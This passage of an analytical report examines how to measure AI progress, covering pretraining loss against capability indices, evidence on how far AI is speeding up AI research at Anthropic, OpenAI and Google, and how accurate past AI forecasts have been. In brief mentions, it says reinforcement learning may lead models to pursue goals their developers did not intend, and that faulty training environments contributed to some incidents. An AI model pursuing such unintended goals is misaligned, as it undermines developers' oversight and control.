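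Suppose an index rises by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, 13 points come from better use of tokens and 2 from a better base model. In the second, 5 points come from better use of tokens and 10 from a better base model. The loss series would show a sharp break between the years, even though the index rose in a straight line.

METR offers this as a possible explanation in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis could be tested by scoring models that aren't allowed to write out their working, since the trend in their scores should change when the trend in loss does. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jump in GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve mathematics problems without written working, which fits the hypothesis, but mathematics is only one type of task.

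The opposite happened in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the ECI's acceleration that year came mainly from OpenAI, whose loss was almost flat at the time. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. An official tracking both measures would have seen the 2024 change only in the ECI and the early 2026 change only in loss.

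### The case for loss as a shared measure

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a more predictable token takes less space to store. An ideal encoder needs −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gave probability p, so OpenAI's reduction in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 nats per token lowers the average from 1.43 bits per token to 1.10.

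Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from progress in compression, which makes perplexity a candidate for a shared benchmark of general intelligence. It would work regardless of how much of the development process AI had taken over. Unlike a score on a test with a fixed set of answers, it doesn't reach 100%. Developers can measure it before any post-training, and they can forecast a large model's loss by training much smaller ones first.

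But a forecast of a model's loss doesn't reveal what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's model at a loss of 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70 either, and warns that existing tests may not cover it. A low loss gives officials a reason to test a new model more broadly, but they can't tell from it whether to start with hacking or biology.

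Pachocki proposes basing a limit on development on loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it this way. The most serious for monitoring is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. As evidence, Kaplan compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
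|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, yet their scores differ by 15.5 points, almost a year of progress at Epoch AI's recent frontier trend of 16.6 points a year. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put the lower-scoring model first.

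The second drawback is that developers could worsen their reported loss without weakening the model. They might change the mix of training data or the format of the test, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that this would cost them almost nothing. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes the log-perplexity infinite, however capable the model is otherwise. This drawback matters much less while companies publish loss voluntarily and nothing depends on it.

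Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's study suggests how much of overall progress a loss series leaves out. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the equation

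ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

so that c measures how fast scores rise among models whose base models predict text equally well. The answer was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. In other words, capability at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

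The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but 19 models is a small sample and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models. Some open-weight developers also use distillation, which could raise scores without changing the base model's loss, so the share at a closed company may be lower. However, the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 shows that the share can be very high for a time.

### Why companies' figures don't compare

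A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and companies use different ones. Suppose one company's tokenizer keeps a word whole and its model gives the word a probability of 25%. The model's loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. Another company's tokenizer cuts the same word into two pieces, and its model gives each piece a probability of 50%. The probability of the whole word is still 25%, but the average loss per token is 0.69.

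Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Comparing loss per token directly would therefore make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. OpenAI's own series may also have this problem, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer tends to produce fewer tokens from the same text, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the series may hide some real progress in 2024.

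Analysts can easily correct for differences between tokenizers by dividing the total loss on a text by its length in characters or bytes, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Ivanov normalised the open-weight results to remove the effect of tokenizers.

Differences in the test text are harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of the two curves. Even the slopes may not be fully comparable, because a model has less room to improve on text that is already easy to predict.

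A fair comparison would require every company to use the same text, and that text to be absent from all their training data. Ivanov did this by collecting material written after the models' training data ended and running the open-weight base models on it. Outsiders can't do the same with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because the companies sell access to finished products and keep the base models private. A government institute with access to those base models could run a secret text through each and publish the loss per byte.

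## How can anyone measure how far AI is speeding up AI research?

AI research automation is the degree to which AI systems do the work of developing new AI systems. People track it because it may make AI progress faster, but a company can automate much of its research without speeding up much, for instance if its experiments still have to wait for chips. Most published figures describe automation, but an official estimating how much time is left needs to know the speed-up.

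In July 2025, CSET brought together company researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. They disagreed widely about how far it would go, but broadly agreed that AI progress might start to compound and that governments should prepare. If progress did compound, people would have less time to respond to each new capability and would probably check less of the research. CSET's report warns of "major strategic surprise", in which research speeds up enormously inside a company and few outsiders notice until the resulting systems are in use. The RAND team considers how far AI is speeding up AI research to be the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

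People outside AI companies see little of how AI speeds up AI research because companies use new models for their own research before releasing them, and because the most revealing figures would also help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information.

CSET also cautions that better data may not settle the disagreement. People who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how research works, so both can accept the same figure. For example, a report that AI writes 90% of a company's code would surprise neither group, so it would do little to show which is right.

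### Code written by AI

By mid-2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Such figures are easy for companies to collect and show that staff rely heavily on the tools, but they are a poor guide to the pace of research.

In July, METR (2026) listed several reasons why the volume of code might overstate its value. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI may also make people over 20 times faster at writing minor code that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code and that nobody would have bothered to write before. Suppose AI code is twice as long as it needs to be, and that after removing the excess, half of the remaining code is minor and worth a tenth as much as the rest. An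 eightfold rise in code then amounts to a 2.2-fold rise in useful output.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

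A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it is a reason to ask Google for an updated index.

### Tasks that AI completes or leads

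OpenAI counts completed research tasks rather than code. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

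This measure is useful because it uses real assignments, with their missing details. It suggests a 50% time horizon of between two and three hours for OpenAI's research work, far shorter than METR's revised estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on tidier software tasks. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The success rate will understate progress if they give better models harder assignments, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents do badly. The measure also gives a routine check the same weight as a decision that sets the direction of a project.

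Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes three measurements: how much of AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people can oversee and intervene in what AI agents do, and how the company divides its computing power. The second is more about CSET's worry over human checking than about speed. For the first, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

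The gap between 26% of the work and more than 80% of the code suggests that people were still directing most of the projects for which Claude wrote the code. A rise in the 26% would therefore mean more than a further rise in the 80%. However, the 26% depends on a judgment about what counts as leading, so a company could move the figure by changing its definition, without changing its research.

Fixed research tasks avoid that problem. Anthropic repeatedly asks new models to make the same kind of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. But such tasks stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from about 20% to saturation in 15 months on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research.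 In August, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

### What staff say about their own speed

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up (METR, 2026), between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is probably too low.

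Surveys are cheap and can cover work that would be hard to study in a trial, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of people's output in its own survey, since someone can finish a task ten times as fast and find that it was hardly worth doing. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, among other things.

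Even a precise figure for the speed-up can be ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one meaning of a fourfold speed-up, which is that the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passed, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The piece describes it as very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. An employee who says "four times" may only mean that coding takes a quarter as long.

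### Where the computing power goes

A company that expects AI agents to do useful research has to give them chips that it could otherwise rent to customers or use for training. The share of computing power it gives them therefore indicates how useful it expects them to be, and a large shift in that share is harder to fake than a survey answer. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, though the company pays less than that to run the models.

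Spending is still an input, and it can rise much faster than output. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that OpenAI researchers' use of AI has grown by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Researchers may be wasting much of the extra AI work. They may also be designing better experiments, or the agents may be ready to run more experiments than the available chips allow. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need to know how much computing power goes to running agents and how much to the experiments they propose.

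### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The slope of a company's capability index comes closest to what officials want to know, because it measures how fast the company's models are improving. An internal index can also include unreleased models. But a steeper slope could come from more chips, more staff or a new training method as well as from AI's help, and only someone with access to the company's records can hope to tell how much each contributed.

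METR had such access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the METR team saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that were never sold on the same timeline as public ones. It did not request or receive access to test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline requests, but METR controlled the methods and conclusions.

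Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR had much less evidence about open-ended work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

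The measured part of this judgement comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) redrew METR's graph to see whether other trend lines would fit.

| Analysis of the index | Pace after the break, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
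| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.6 to 1.7 |

The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. So the index is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but poor evidence of how much.

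Newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely because they continued along the steeper line. From public models alone, a reader could argue that Mythos was a single leap and the underlying pace had not changed. dprkay's version of this argument accepts that the pace rose but attributes part of the gain to a leap, perhaps because Mythos was a larger model.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. "Twice as fast as before" therefore doesn't necessarily mean "twice as fast as without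 AI." AI's effect could also be larger than the change in pace, because progress without AI might have slowed as the easier ideas ran out.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the index can't establish whether the company is above or below 2.

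How much faster would researchers have to work to double overall progress? Cotra offers a rough calculation. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress and compute one-third, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments, which a simple economic model combines as

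R = L^0.5 × K^0.5

where R is the rate of algorithmic progress, L is labour and K is computing power for experiments. With K unchanged, doubling R takes four times as much L and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match shouldn't count for much, because METR considered the polls very loose evidence and the calculation depends on assumptions that nobody has tested well. METR guessed in its July note that research would double in speed when researchers were only about 3.5 times as fast.

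### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI and, as Mowshowitz points out, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. One researcher's preferred explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

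Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible reason, since a method that doubled one company's pace would be valuable to the rest. But readers can't check the 80%, which is a subjective estimate by people who saw the evidence. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

An earlier disclosure shows how such access can add detail to a public statement. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the help from AI as substantial but put the resulting speed-up below twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97.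 The public statement was accurate, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was to twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Did Anthropic simply speed up late?

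If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning gave Anthropic the same boost it had given OpenAI in 2024, only about a year later, then AI assistance played a much smaller role in Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's speed-up came with its first reasoning models, and nobody credited it to coding agents. If AI assistance had then caused a second speed-up, we might expect at least one company to be moving at four times its original pace, but each of the two seems to have doubled its pace only once.

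The 1.4 in the table fits this reading, because a company that is catching up will have a steeper line than the industry as a whole. Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

Evidence from other companies also favours nostalgebraist's view. Google's index showed no acceleration up to October. IFP, a policy research group in Washington, notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that a similar boost should have appeared at OpenAI. OpenAI's pretraining loss did fall faster in 2026, but part of that change in pace reflects how flat the loss had been in earlier years.

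Catching up late with OpenAI's methods does not easily explain, on its own, the acceleration on Anthropic's index. In 2024, the industry's frontier sped up from about 8 ECI points a year to about 16. dprkay puts Anthropic's recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year, and dividing by METR's speed-up factor of 1.9 gives about 15 before the break. Anthropic was therefore already improving about as fast as the industry did after its 2024 speed-up. It had also released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. If Anthropic had only caught up with OpenAI's methods, its pace should have risen to about 16 points a year, but it rose to nearly twice that.

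This comparison is weaker because it mixes two indices. Anthropic's earlier pace on Epoch AI's index was only a little higher than OpenAI's had been, nostalgebraist finds. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview release, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index rise faster than an independent one.

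METR and nostalgebraist both allow that something other than AI assistance may have started the acceleration in late 2025. They disagree mainly about why the faster pace has lasted. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and computing power, which should have helped it test the late-arrival explanation. That access is a good reason to think AI was contributing substantially by October 2026, but a figure as high as 80% would be hard to defend on the public evidence alone.

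Another year of progress at the same rate would do little to show which explanation is right. OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after it sped up in 2024, so both explanations are compatible with a steady, faster trend. But if AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up research further, and Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating unless something else holds it back. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be even stronger evidence of this, because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning models.

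## How accurate have forecasts based on indicators been?

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. The errors were largest in 2021 and 2022 and smaller in 2025. Forecasts of what AI would do outside of tests, such as how much money it would earn, have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The forecasts that governments would most like to rely on, such as when AI will take over AI research, mostly can't be checked yet.

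### Scoring a forecast

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their lowest score when they report the probability they believe. If you believe an event is 70% likely, your expected score is 0.21 if you say 70% and 0.30 if you say 100%.

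Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the year from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three questions are far too few to judge a method, since even well-calibrated forecasts of 60% should fail four times in ten.

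With more questions, analysts can check whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration doesn't show that forecasts are informative, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated.

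When forecasters give a 90% range for a number, the range should contain the result nine times out of ten. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, and a year later two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more out of four only about 5% of the time if the questions were independent.

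Waiting for outcomes takes years, so analysts also backtest. They fit a method to older data and check its forecasts against later results they already have. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six methods this way, using 38 models. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or its training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score. For its real forecasts, Apollo predicted a model's rating on the LM Arena leaderboard from its release date, then predicted a benchmark score from that rating.

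A backtest covers only conditions that have already occurred. Almost all of Apollo's data came from models that did little reasoning before they answered. Some of the researchers thought their forecasts were too low for that reason, and they were right on two of the three benchmarks.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, runs two of the projects in the table below. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's forecasts on the first 38 questions to resolve. The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)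 covers the survey the institute ran in April and May.

RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The Apollo figures for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench assume strong elicitation, while the RE-Bench figure assumes little elicitation.

| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
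|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | AI wins mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
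| Apollo, February 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Apollo, February 2025 | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Apollo, February 2025 | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
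| METR's long-run trend | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Just under 20 hours | About 40 hours in November 2026 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The worst miss in the table is for MATH, a set of competition problems. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% by the time the question closed and expected the score to pass 50% only in 2025. It did so in 2022, when Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Minerva's results came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have looked too optimistic. A single closing date can make a forecaster look much better or worse than they are, which is a reason to score the same forecast at several dates.

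In July 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following year, which were much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of the forecast range and the MMLU result at the 66th. Steinhardt made the forecasts partly by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating the gain from each. For MATH, Steinhardt found a combined gain of 14 points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18. Steinhardt had identified most of the sources but forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

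Forecasters in the 2022 tournament repeated the earlier mistake on a larger scale. Across the olympiad question and three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY), superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts assigned 24.6%. The superforecasters' 2.3% on the olympiad has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. These misses are only weakly independent, though, because all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, and a forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong.

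Some of the error came from secrecy, because forecasters were trying to predict a score that already existed but was not public. A participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament commented on Steinhardt's post that they had sat out the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for many months before the public did.

### Were the 2025 forecasts really better?

On average, the AI Digest forecasters were close. They were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Some who forecast too low on Cybench hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny.

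The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and then OpenAI announced that its o3 model had reached 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median forecast made before the announcement, a year early. People who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores, which helped bring the overall median to 40%. The forecasters therefore failed to predict the jump, but predicted the following year well after seeing it.

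The people in the survey also differed from those in earlier contests. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of its forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will forecast more accurately in a year when progress is fast. But within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later.

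The LEAP survey suggests that experts still tend to forecast too little progress. When it opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Eighteen days later, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, so more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

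The LEAP experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. Reaching that from the 1.5 hours they had been shown would take 2.4 doublings in about four years, or one every 18 to 23 months. The longest doubling time METR had published was about seven months. The experts may have expected a slowdown, or they may not have worked out the doubling time their answer implied. An office that collects forecasts could find out which by asking for the doubling time as well as the date.

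*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated progress on at least one measure. It predicted that coding agents would score higher on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 than the best model had by the end of the year. Its central forecast, that AI would take over AI research during 2027, can't be assessed yet. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its expected dates slightly earlier, but that revision doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate.

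Some public predictions for 2025 were much too bold. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, a statement *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. The paper also lists Aidan McLau's prediction of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. No o-series model solved one in 2025.

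*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about a similar event, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. In November 2025, the median expert gave the same 60%, but by 2040. A constant chance of about 6% a year would add up to 60% over 15 years. But we can learn little about timing from a single probability with such a distant deadline, because an expert who expected a solution in 2027 and one who expected it in 2039 could both answer 60%. An official deciding when to prepare would need to know which of them was right.

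### Why benchmark forecasts tend to be low

The same people who underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress on climate technology, so ordinary caution about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

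AI forecasts have also been too high where developers weren't trying hard to improve performance. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters expected 70.4% on a benchmark of how well image-recognition systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, but the best system reached 66.6%. Results beat the forecasts on the other three benchmarks, which measured plain ability.

A benchmark also becomes a target once people start forecasting it. Developers pick tests on which they can show progress, and tests with clear answers suit reinforcement learning. Cotra made ten predictions about particular tasks for 2026 and scored them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and noted that this also makes them easier for AI. The tendency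 to predict too little progress may therefore not extend to abilities that nobody has turned into a test.

### Extrapolation and expert judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasters' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

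These results cover all 38 questions, on topics from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH or MMLU. The tournament is a good reason to start every forecast from the trend, but it doesn't prove that trends predict AI progress more accurately than experts do.

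Apollo's and the AI Digest's forecasts can be compared more directly, because they covered three of the same benchmarks and were made a month or two apart. Apollo's extrapolation was slightly closer on SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench, by one and four points respectively. The AI Digest's survey was far closer on RE-Bench, but Apollo's data for that benchmark came only from agents with little elicitation. Apollo expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench in December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033, and models did so by the end of 2025. These results don't show that either approach is more accurate.

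Extrapolation involves judgement too, because someone has to choose where the trend begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. A year of growth from there gives these forecasts:

| Data used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
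|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's new measurements that month put recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the middle trend was almost exactly right, though nobody could have been sure of that in January. Cotra's forecast for the end of the year combined the long-run trend with the chance of a faster one, and had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The result was near the top of Cotra's range.

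The outcome is also uncertain, because METR changed its tasks between the forecast and the result. The January update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed. A forecast of GPT-5's horizon that was right before the update could therefore have been wrong after it.

AI systems may soon supply many of these forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest between professional forecasters and AI bots on general questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so averaging many forecasts isn't enough if most of them are poor. Bots are cheap enough to produce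 a new forecast every day, which would help an office whose experts meet twice a year.

### How far a trend can be carried

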